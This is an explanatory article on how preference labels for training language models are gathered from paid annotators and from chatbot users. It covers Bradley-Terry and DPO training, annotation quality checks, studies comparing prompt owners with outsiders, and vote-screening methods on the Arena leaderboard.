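# Preference labels from ordinary users of language models: quality problems and their effect on alignment data

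## How preference labels are collected from hired annotators and from users

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels in bulk and use them late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to steer it towards answers that people like. Most of the labels used to come from paid annotators working under supervision. Chatbot users now supply many of them too, while using the chatbot for their own purposes.

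Researchers disagree about whether to trust these user labels. Some would trust them because the person who typed a prompt knows best what it meant. Others distrust any label that nobody checks. A third group would filter the labels statistically by estimating which users pay attention.

### From a click to a training signal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why her sourdough loaves come out dense, and the chatbot shows two answers side by side. Answer A lists ten possible causes, while answer B suggests that the dough needed longer to rise and asks how warm the kitchen is. She clicks B because her kitchen is cold.

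Once a user has chosen between two answers, the company has a training record. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes this record as a prompt, two answers and a label, which is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if the second was. Some companies store more. Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, also keeps the earlier conversation, any uploaded files, the settings and the name of the model behind each answer, according to Google's *Feedback* policy page. The record doesn't include the user's circumstances unless she mentioned them, or show how carefully she chose.

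To learn from such records, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every answer has a score, s, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(B) − s(A))))

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the formula predicts that people choose B about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both scores in the first example leaves it at 73%. A label therefore doesn't indicate whether either answer was good.

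The scores come from a reward model, which is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. For the click on B, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the user had clicked A by mistake, it would have been −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Each label raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for the click on B and 0.73 for the mistaken click on A. In this example, where the model already ranks the pair correctly, a wrong label therefore changes the scores nearly three times as much as a right one. Over many similar pairs, the changes cancel out once the model's predicted probability for B matches the share of people who chose B.

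The finished reward model then scores the chatbot's answers in place of people. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same goal, high reward minus a drift penalty of strength β, and solved for the ideal chatbot. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the equation expresses reward through probabilities:

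reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Bradley-Terry depends only on this gap, so the language model can learn from the labels directly. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the probability of B relative to A by about 22,000. Raising the probability of each of 300 word-pieces by 3.4% is enough to do this, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces. A DPO update makes the chosen answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, and it gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model currently disagrees with the label. A mistaken click on an easy pair therefore gets a large weight here too.

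Developers use both DPO and reward models with reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to code and more stable to train. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, nonetheless chose a reward model with reinforcement learning because it had performed much better than DPO in earlier tests on similar data. The choice has little effect on label quality, since both methods apply the same formula to the same clicks.

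### Professional annotation

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT, is an early example of a model trained on preference labels from hired annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which, among other tasks, they ranked answers that the researchers had also ranked. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers. Those who passed were trained, given written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt they ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs to compare.

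These labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce 50%. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time, which suggests that the test was not the reason for the agreement. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the labelers had to infer what the customer wanted and skip prompts they could not understand. The researchers acknowledged that labelers might misinterpret what the user had meant. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI took its comparisons from conversations between its hired trainers and the chatbot.

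HelpSteer3-Preference, a larger and more recent dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025, contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Again, the annotators did not write the prompts, which came from two public collections of real ChatGPT conversations. Two vendors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated, recruited and managed the annotators. They required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English.

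Annotators follow several pages of guidelines. They first check whether to skip the task, which they do for many reasons, including personal data, unsafe content, requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and anything that depends on events after July 2024. These exclusions leave out a good part of what people ask chatbots about. If the task is not skipped, the annotator rates each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The annotator then records a preference on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justifies it in 10 to 50 words. Annotators may look facts up with a search engine but may not consult another AI.

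Three to five annotators judge each pair independently. The team keeps the three judgements that are closest together and drops the rest. For example, if five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the team drops +1 and +3, and the average of the remaining three rounds to −2. The team discards the whole item if even the closest three differ by more than two points, or if any annotator marks neither answer as valid.

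Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on the remaining data. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and the weighted version penalizes larger disagreements more. The figure is high partly because the filter had already removed conflicting judgements, so it is weak evidence of how well the 6,400 annotators agreed before filtering.

Guidelines also affect what a label means. The code annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons picked the better program 54.8% of the time, barely above chance, on a benchmark that scores correctness alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused this result. The choice of vendor may also affect labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, around −2 and +2, while Translated's scores clustered near zero,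 though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

Repeated labels help catch bad items, but to catch bad annotators, companies mix in gold questions, which are test items whose answers they already know. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, an annotator who answers by coin toss passes about 5% of the time, while one who is right on 95% of such items passes about 99% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for gold questions in preference work: the right answer must be clear, and the question must look like the other items. They propose selecting the pairs for which an existing reward model's predictions are most confident, perhaps with a human expert checking the selection.

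An experiment with 90 annotators on the survey platform Prolific compared disguised test questions with the traditional kind, which openly tell the reader which option to select. Annotators who passed every disguised question were more accurate on the ordinary items than those who missed one, and the gap was wider than with the open instructions. If a bonus depends on the test, an annotator who is nearly certain to pass can put in less effort, until passing is no longer quite so certain. In the study's mathematical model, extra gold questions (those with known answers) therefore help much less than textbook statistics would predict.

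Expert review is the other standard check. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes teams that measure how often annotators agree with one another and with experts, and keep only those who agree closely with the experts. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the industry relies heavily on expert review, but they think it is poorly suited to preferences because two careful people can honestly prefer different answers. They suggest checking whether annotators are consistent with their own earlier choices instead. Preference data remains noisy despite these checks, and the paper cites noise rates above 20% in many datasets.

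### The routes by which users supply labels

The best-known way of collecting preference labels from users is ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks for a choice, with only a line or two of instructions. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, quotes one version: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The same user had seen pairs that differed by one capital letter, and pairs in which both answers were wrong. ChatGPT has also written a second reply to the same prompt and then asked whether it was better, worse or the same as the first. In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, a user named Ibrahim pointed out that this question sometimes appeared when the first reply had never loaded.

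Companies use side-by-side choices to test models as well as to train them. In an A/B test, a company gives a new model to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the current model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists preferences in side-by-side comparisons among the measures the company checks in such tests, along with thumbs ratings and usage patterns. The two answers can come from different models. In a forum thread, *GPT-4o testing o1-reasoning*, users reported comparisons between an answer from GPT-4o and one from o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

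Users do not have to take part when asked to choose between responses. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user objects to unpaid testing and deletes the chat whenever the question comes up. Another, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, admits to skipping both answers or picking one at random when short of time. A few forum posts cannot show how common these habits are, but they do show that the labels come only from users who are willing to click, and that some of those clicks do not reflect a preference.

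Arena, the public site earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects votes from people who came at least partly to compare models. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then votes for a model, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it uses keywords to filter out conversations that gave them away. A Bradley-Terry calculation turns the votes into a ranking, with one score per model instead of one per answer. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

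Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record a judgment of one answer rather than a comparison of two. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify a better answer, so it can't be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. It also depends on how harsh or lenient the user is. In a comparison, this effect largely cancels out because the same person judges both answers. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes for much the same reason, since they saw no way to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

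Companies can still train on thumbs ratings. OpenAI used them as an added reward signal in the April 2025 ChatGPT update that it later rolled back. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on business customers' chats by default, but may do so when a customer rates an answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, allows training on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out. It is less clear how much weight comparison-mode clicks have in training. In its 2025 account of the update, OpenAI named thumbs data as a training signal but side-by-side preferences only as a test measure.

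| | Professional annotation | User labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt | Usually someone else, whose intent the annotator must guess | The person who judges the answers |
| Expertise | Vendors screen for degrees, work experience or fluency | Nobody screens; users know their own purpose, though perhaps not the subject |
| Incentive | Pay, sometimes a bonus, and the risk of losing the work | The hope of a better chatbot; on Arena, free access to models |
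| Instructions | Pages of guidelines, often with training | A line or two on the screen |
| Repeated labels | Three to five per pair in HelpSteer3-Preference | One |
| Who chooses to respond | The company selects people and assigns items | Users select themselves and can skip any item |
| Cost to the company | Wages, vendors' fees and checking | A second generated answer and some of the user's patience |
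| Scale | 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference | About 240,000 votes on Arena by January 2024; potentially far more inside a popular chatbot |

### Why the usual checks do not carry over

Gold questions work with hired annotators because the company decides what each annotator sees next. According to Cai and Li, the method fails for user labels because the platform does not control the queries. Planting a test in a user's own conversation, by pairing a sound answer with a deliberately broken one, would require the platform to know which answer is sound for a prompt that nobody has examined. It would also mean serving broken answers to customers.

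Getting a second label for a user's question about her sourdough raises a privacy problem, because it means showing her conversation to a stranger. The stranger also doesn't know that her kitchen is cold, and might reasonably prefer an answer that lists ten causes. Their disagreement would then reflect what each of them knew, not carelessness on her part. Asking her to judge the same pair again a week later would avoid that problem, but she has no duty to answer and little reason to. Expert review is impractical because there are too many prompts, and each is new and would have to be worked through separately.

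If each annotator is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five about 90%. A single label from an equally accurate user is right only 75% of the time. It is also impossible to identify bad labels by looking at them one at a time. If response B has a 73% chance of being preferred to response A under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of careful people should still choose A, so one click on A doesn't show that the user was careless.

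Chiang and colleagues look for suspicious voters on Arena by checking patterns across many votes. Prompts differ from visitor to visitor, but the same pairs of models recur, so they can compare each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models and add up the evidence over a visitor's whole record. Because users cast fewer than three votes on average, most records are too short to identify anyone as suspicious. A chatbot that people use every day could collect longer records, which Cai and Li's proposal requires. They suggest drawing the two answers from models of unequal strength and measuring how often each user picks the stronger model's answer.

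## The case for letting users judge answers to their own prompts

Supporters of user labels argue that professional annotators have to guess what someone else wanted, and that better checks cannot remove this weakness. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Search Arena* that "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt". Search-engine researchers had already reached a similar view. At Microsoft, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, treat the searcher's own judgement as the gold standard and count any outsider's departure from it as an error. On this view, even a careful, expert and well-paid third-party annotator (anyone who judges answers to a prompt that someone else wrote) can pick the wrong answer.

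### What the prompt leaves out

Most prompts leave a lot unsaid. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o sort 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test language models. It classed 76% as open-ended (many different detailed answers would do), 27% as needing a single short answer, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking information that any answer would need. A prompt could fall into more than one class. For just over half of the prompts, three language models all judged that a good answer required more context.

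One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose the person asking has high blood pressure and is deciding whether to give up coffee. Answer A describes antioxidants and alertness and concludes that three or four cups a day are fine for most adults. Answer B is shorter. It warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure for a few hours and suggests taking a reading before and after a cup. An outsider who sees only the prompt will probably choose A, because it is fuller and answers the question as written. The user chooses B, because A leaves out coffee's effect on blood pressure, which is what she needed to know.

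Asking more outsiders would not help, because they all lack the same fact and so would make the same mistake. Five of them would choose A, and the company would record unanimous agreement on the wrong label. Thomas and colleagues give an example from web search. Someone who types an organisation's name often just wants its website. Assessors who don't realise this give no credit for finding the site, and further labels from the same assessors repeat the error.

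However, users' labels do not add the missing fact to the training data. The record leaves out her blood pressure, just as it left out the cold kitchen, so a reward model can learn only how often people who ask this question prefer each answer. If a third of them have a reason to prefer B, about 33% of users' labels will favor B, compared with perhaps 5% of outsiders' labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A would lead by 0.7 points with users' labels and by 2.9 with outsiders'. The users' labels describe the people asking much more accurately, but A still scores higher, so the trained chatbot will still tend to give this user the wrong answer. An answer that first asked about her health might please both the people who prefer A and those who prefer B. User labels could show this if the chatbot sometimes offered such an answer.

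Malaviya and colleagues tested how much missing context matters by using language models to invent plausible details about the user, such as whether she has hypertension. They kept each pair of answers the same and showed the details only to the judges. When the judges were language models, the added context changed the overall winner in all three pairs of chatbots, although one pair had been almost level. For example, these judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it.

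Human judges compared answers to 100 prompts for each pair of chatbots, and in every pair they favoured the same chatbot overall with and without the context. They agreed with one another 3 to 5 percentage points more often when they had the context, but chance could explain the rise. This is weaker support than the coffee example might suggest. It doesn't refute the argument, because individual verdicts can change in both directions without changing the totals. The judges were also reading invented details about a stranger, which is a poor substitute for having the need themselves.

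### Knowledge of the subject and of current use

Supporters add that users often know their subject better than a hired annotator. A programmer asking about her own code knows what it is for and which fixes she has already tried. Research on search engines gives this some support. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) describes two relevant earlier studies. In one, experts judged results for programming and biomedical searches better than generalists, who paid too much attention to whether the search words stood out on the page. In the other, people who had devised a search topic agreed more with outside experts on that topic than with outside non-experts.

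Those findings favour experts, though, and many users aren't experts in what they ask about, which is often why they ask. A patient with a question about her medication understands her reason for asking better than a pharmacist would, but she probably knows less about the drug.

User labels also cover prompts that professional datasets can miss. A professional dataset fixes its prompts at one moment and may leave out awkward ones such as medical questions, as HelpSteer3-Preference does. Users still ask those questions, and their labels cover new events and uses as they arise. Their requests are also varied. Simple factual lookups made up only about a fifth of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues collected.

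The way people phrase a request may also affect which model they prefer. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, rewrote 100 standard coding problems to suit four invented users, one of them a beginner. They scored the answers first on correctness and then by asking language models to judge from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original problems and on 77% of the rewritten ones. When the problems were reworded neutrally, adding nothing about the user, the figure was 6%. If people respond as these judges did, labels gathered on standard prompts could favour the wrong model for beginners. Whether people do is unclear, because human annotators mostly agreed with the judges on the original problems, but a small check on the rewritten ones was inconclusive.

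### People who asked compared with outsiders

Three studies test the argument more directly by having both the person who asked and outsiders judge the same material. All three used systems that predate current chatbots.

Chouldechova and Mease had the cleanest design, because the same people judged both their own queries and other people's. Over 19 weeks they collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors in the United States had typed into Google for their own reasons. In each experiment, a query went to its owner and to five other assessors from the same pool, with no indication of whose it was. Each assessor saw two lists of ten search results and chose the one they would prefer if the query were their own, or expressed no preference. In five of the six experiments, the researchers knew which list was better on average, because they had made the other list by worsening Google's ranking.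 This let them measure accuracy as well as disagreement.

Owners did better than outsiders in all five experiments, and significantly so in three. Their advantage was small, between 0.003 and 0.049 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse list) to +1 (always choosing the better one). But even a small advantage can save many judgements when the difference between the lists is hard to see. The table shows how many judgements it would take to establish which list was better.

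| How the worse list differed from the better one | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results 42–50 instead of 12–20, below the same top result | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Two results near the top swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Result 21 inserted in fifth place of a list drawn mostly from results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
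| Results for the query with its third word deleted | 24 | 43 | 44% |

The two largest savings call for some caution because in both experiments the better list was Google's actual top ten, which an owner might have remembered from her original search. The researchers designed the first experiment to rule this out, and owners still did significantly better in it. Owners and outsiders also had the same pay and experience, so the study is good evidence that knowing the purpose of a query helps, but it does not show that an unpaid user would outperform a trained annotator.

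In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) found larger disagreements. For 45 days in late 2021 and early 2022, 51 students and staff at a university in China put their own questions to a simulated search chatbot, whose replies came from 25 people using search engines. Users rated every reply and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, in groups of three, then rated transcripts while trying to take the user's point of view. Judging by the published percentages, this comparison covered only about 159 of the study's 1,131 conversations.

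The outsiders' median rating of a conversation exactly matched the user's own rating 33% of the time. Many of the mismatches were between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised agreement to 62%. For preference labels, the order of the ratings matters more than the exact grade. When a user had rated two of her conversations differently, the outsiders agreed with her order 71% or 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the three outsiders' ratings. These were separate conversations, though, and two answers to one prompt could be easier or harder to tell apart.

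The annotators then revised their ratings and finally discussed them as a group. Their agreement with one another on whole conversations rose from slightly below chance to almost perfect (kappa 0.96), but their exact agreement with users rose only from 33% to 35%. Professional annotation relies heavily on agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but here that agreement was a poor guide to what the user thought.

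Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations where the user and outside raters differed by at least two grades. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. The most common complaint, in eight cases, was that replies were too short, while three users found them too long and two had waited too long for an answer. The outsiders had rarely misread the user's purpose. They had mostly misjudged the user's patience, which the user also knows best.

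In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) studied chatbots designed to respond with empathy. They used 1,920 conversations in which participants had acted out a situation with one of four older chatbots and then rated it. In October 2023, the researchers had three outsiders rate each transcript. The correlation between the outsiders' ratings and the participants' was only 0.32.

Averages for whole chatbots correlated at 0.97, although that figure is imprecise because there were so few chatbots. The high correlation fits an older result reported by Chouldechova and Mease, that replacing the topic authors' judgements with outsiders' made little difference when comparing search systems. Outsiders may be good enough at judging which of two systems is better overall but still be unreliable on the single pair of answers that a preference label records.

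Hidden intent can't explain much of the gap in the empathy study, because the researchers had assigned the situations. GPT-4 read the same transcripts, also without access to the participants' private thoughts, and its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58. Something else must therefore explain some of the human outsiders' shortfall. Carelessness may be one cause, since the outsiders barely agreed with one another and Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the submitted assignments.

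Microsoft found something similar with its search engine, Bing. Thomas and colleagues compared several kinds of labeller with searchers' own judgements, using about 2.5 million pairs of results. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best-trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate, Microsoft employees 24% and GPT-4 28%. Training helped outsiders predict what searchers wanted, and the results are evidence that both other people and language models can judge on a user's behalf. They also suggest using user labels as Microsoft did, by collecting a modest number of careful ones and using them to choose the people or model to label the rest. However, Microsoft's searchers gave deliberate feedback and staff reviewed some of it, whereas a quick click in comparison mode is neither deliberate nor reviewed.

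### Knowing what one wants, what is correct and what will help later

The claim that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts combines three claims that need different evidence: that users know what they want, that they can tell whether an answer is correct, and that they know what will serve them later. The woman with high blood pressure knows why she asked about coffee, but she may not know whether answer B is right about how long the effect of caffeine lasts. If another answer assured her that regular drinkers have nothing to worry about, she might well prefer it today and regret it in a year.

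The argument from hidden intent best supports the first claim, because users' advantage over outsiders is mainly knowledge of their own purposes, circumstances and tastes. This knowledge sometimes helps them judge correctness too. A programmer who knows that her code must run on an old phone can reject an answer that needs a new one. In the Google experiments, owners were better at choosing lists that were superior by an independent standard, but that standard measured ranking quality, and a relevant page can still be false. Someone who asks a question to learn the answer can't check it against what she already knows. She could test it by running the code or taking her blood pressure, but comparison mode prompts her to choose before she has had the chance.

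*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared users' opinions of a model with how well they did when using it. In one task, 350 people recruited online worked on one of five crosswords for half an hour. Each could send any message to one of four GPT-3-era language models for help. On all five puzzles, people rated one of these models, TextDavinci, the most helpful. Yet they filled in significantly more letters correctly with it on only one puzzle, and on another they did significantly worse.

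There was a similar mismatch with TextBabbage, a smaller model also trained to follow instructions. Users found it more fluent and easier to use than the two models without such training, but they got only 47% of letters right with it, compared with 55% and 56% with the other two. That difference could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident errors for help. In one exchange, TextBabbage named the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup, which France won.

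Users' ratings matched their accuracy better in a separate quiz with 342 people. TextDavinci again got the highest rating for helpfulness, 4.6 out of 5, and this time people also answered the most questions correctly with it (69%, against 48% to 54% with the other models). Users' ratings can therefore carry some information about correctness, but how much depends on the task.

The crossword result is also limited as evidence about comparison mode. Each person used only one model and never saw two answers side by side, which might have exposed some of the errors. The researchers chose the puzzles, so the study tests whether users can recognise useful help but provides little evidence about whether they know their own purposes. Current models make far fewer mistakes of the World Cup kind, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for users to notice.

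The claim about later benefit has the least support. If a student prefers a finished essay to a set of hints, her choice shows what she wants now, but it is no evidence of how she will do in the exam. None of these studies later asked users whether the answers they preferred had helped them. The owners in the Google study judged results for searches they had made earlier, but the instructions asked which results they would prefer as the person searching, not which had turned out to be useful.

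## The case against labels that nobody checks

The argument from hidden intent assumes that the user reads both answers. If a woman with high blood pressure clicks on the left-hand answer just to get the question off her screen, her label doesn't reflect what she knows about her health. Critics of user labels object that she has no reason to read carefully and that nobody finds out if she doesn't.

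Careful comparison takes time. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge a sample of Arena votes and check the facts with a search engine, each comparison took three to five minutes on average. Volunteers get nothing for spending that long. One vote among so many hardly moves the ranking, and Arena shows volunteers the models' names as soon as they vote, whatever they choose. Those who mainly want to know which models they have been talking to have a reason to vote quickly. People using a chatbot's comparison mode also have a reason to hurry, because a random click gets them back to work sooner.

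Hired annotators are also tempted to label carelessly, but they can lose the work for it. The company can't tell which volunteers are careless, so it has no grounds for trusting any particular label and no idea how many to discount. Critics can make this argument without showing that most volunteers are careless.

Users who come with a question have their own reason to read the answers, but they can stop once they find one that is good enough. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, which put those users in much the same position as ChatGPT users in comparison mode. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May reports that their votes favoured the model on the left. Users would produce this pattern if they read the left-hand answer first and never properly compared it with the other, though there may be other explanations. Arena did not publish the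 size of the bias.

### Apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) divides poor votes into three kinds. Apathetic votes come from people who don't care enough to judge and choose more or less at random. Adversarial votes come from people trying to push a particular model up the ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with a question so open-ended that neither answer is clearly better.

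Only adversarial votes involve bad intent. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that deliberate manipulation could change Arena's ranking if the site lacked defences such as bot protection. They worked with Arena's developers to strengthen those defences.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of apathy alone using 55,000 votes that Arena had released, covering 64 models. They treated the ranking these votes produced as correct, then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones and tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

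| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were randomized, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. On average, random votes pull every win rate towards 50% without changing which of two models is ahead. For example, a model that beats another 73% of the time would win about 71% of the time. The five-place moves must therefore come mostly from chance, which affects rankings most when scores are close.

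A rough calculation suggests that these scores were very close. With 55,000 votes and 64 models, each model appears in about 1,700 votes. For a model that wins half of them, randomizing a tenth of the votes typically shifts its win rate by about half a percentage point. But sampling error already made that win rate uncertain by about 1.2 points. If half a point can move a model five places, ranks in the middle of the table were unreliable even before the researchers added random votes. The simulation is good evidence that those ranks are fragile, but weaker evidence that apathetic voters are the cause.

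Nobody knew whether 10% was a realistic share of apathetic voters. Zhao and colleagues write that they had no way to estimate the share, and they found no studies of how ordinary visitors to such sites behave. The true figure could have been 2% or 40%.

Far fewer votes can change which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to change Arena's top-ranked model. This is a worst case because the method selects the most influential votes, and those votes may have been cast carefully.

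The same study compared Arena with MT-bench, a test with carefully written prompts and expert judges. MT-bench's ranking was noticeably more robust. The researchers think the experts and the prompts are the likely reason, which supports the critics. However, rankings based on language models' judgements were no more robust overall than those based on crowd votes, even though a language model doesn't skip the second answer to save time. Sensitivity also depended on how close the models' scores were. Close scores therefore seem to explain more of the fragility than careless voters do. Neither study trained a model on the altered votes, so their results apply to rankings and not directly to alignment.

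### Why carelessness looks like honest disagreement

Zhao and colleagues argue that sites can't easily spot and remove careless voters, because careful people also disagree so much. They recruited four computer science undergraduates with a keen interest in language research to judge answers from four pairs of models to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students judged the answers on thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. They had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification.

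The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two judges and equals 0 when agreement is at chance level. The 20 results (five qualities for each of four pairs of models) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06. If two options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.06 means two judges agree about 53% of the time. Agreement was only slightly higher, at about 0.10, when the students compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o.

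This is close to the worst case for agreement, because the researchers deliberately chose subjective questions. They don't report how many questions the students judged. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, working on more ordinary prompts, agreed about 73% of the time. The students were also judging questions other people had written, so some of their disagreement may have come from different guesses about what the asker wanted.

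Even so, the study shows why a single odd vote proves little. If attentive people split evenly between two answers, someone who votes at random will too, so no number of votes on such pairs would identify her. On pairs where 73% of attentive people prefer one answer, she would choose it only 50% of the time, but a site would still need about 45 of her votes to tell the difference with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If attentive people split 60 to 40, it would need about 265. Few Arena visitors vote that often. The calculation also requires knowing how attentive people would split, which can't be observed directly for a prompt that only one person has typed.

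Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would make matters worse. The woman with high blood pressure disagrees with most people about the coffee answers because she knows something they don't. A filter based on agreement would remove her label along with the careless ones, even though hers is the label that supporters of user judgement most want to keep.

Zhao and colleagues don't regard arbitrary votes as noise, because an even split between two models on a type of question suggests that the models are about equally good at it. But when such questions make up most of the data, they can hide real differences between the models on other questions.

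They think it is more promising to check a user's overall ranking of models, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree about which systems are better. They also suggest asking voters to write a reason for their choice. This might make apathetic voters think, or it might discourage them from voting. It would also add work for careful voters, and a site that depends on volunteers can't ask them to do too much.

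### The checks that Arena documented

Arena checks its votes mainly for automation and abuse. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 lists Cloudflare's bot protection on all traffic, Google's reCAPTCHA on every chat and vote, and a daily limit on votes from each IP address (roughly, each internet connection). The site also reduces the number of very common prompts, filters out low-quality data, and delays the release of rankings so that staff can deal with problems by hand.

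Some of these measures remove a lot of data. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for July 2025, the site limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. Another filter, for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, catches less than 4%.

Bots are easier to catch than inattentive people because they tend to vote in bulk, repeat prompts and behave unlike a person at a keyboard. Checks for these signs would not stop someone who votes without reading, because she uses an ordinary browser, passes reCAPTCHA, stays well under the daily limit and types a question that nobody has asked before.

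The policy also includes the test by which Chiang and colleagues compare a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. The site codes a vote for the first model as 0 and a vote for the second as 1, then calculates a p-value, which is low when the vote is unusual:

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as the new one) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

If 27 of 100 earlier voters chose the second model, another vote for it gets a p-value of 28/101, or about 0.28. A vote for the first model always gets a p-value of 1, because every earlier vote is at least as high as 0. The site then combines a visitor's p-values by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

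M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … )

The rarer a visitor's choice, the more it adds to M. The site flags the visitor if M passes a threshold that rises by about 2 with each vote and includes a margin for chance. It checks at five randomly chosen points within the first 100 votes, so that nobody can time their behaviour around the test. A visitor who votes only three times has an 86% chance of never being checked.

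The formula would probably miss a visitor who votes at random, even after many votes. Suppose a visitor votes 50 times on pairs of models that split 73 to 27, with the more popular model listed second half the time. M would average about 29 for an attentive visitor and about 41 for a random voter, but the threshold would be above 120 at either setting that Chiang and colleagues tried. Ties and more lopsided pairs raise these totals, but the formula is still much better at spotting someone who keeps making very rare choices than someone who makes the popular choice half the time.

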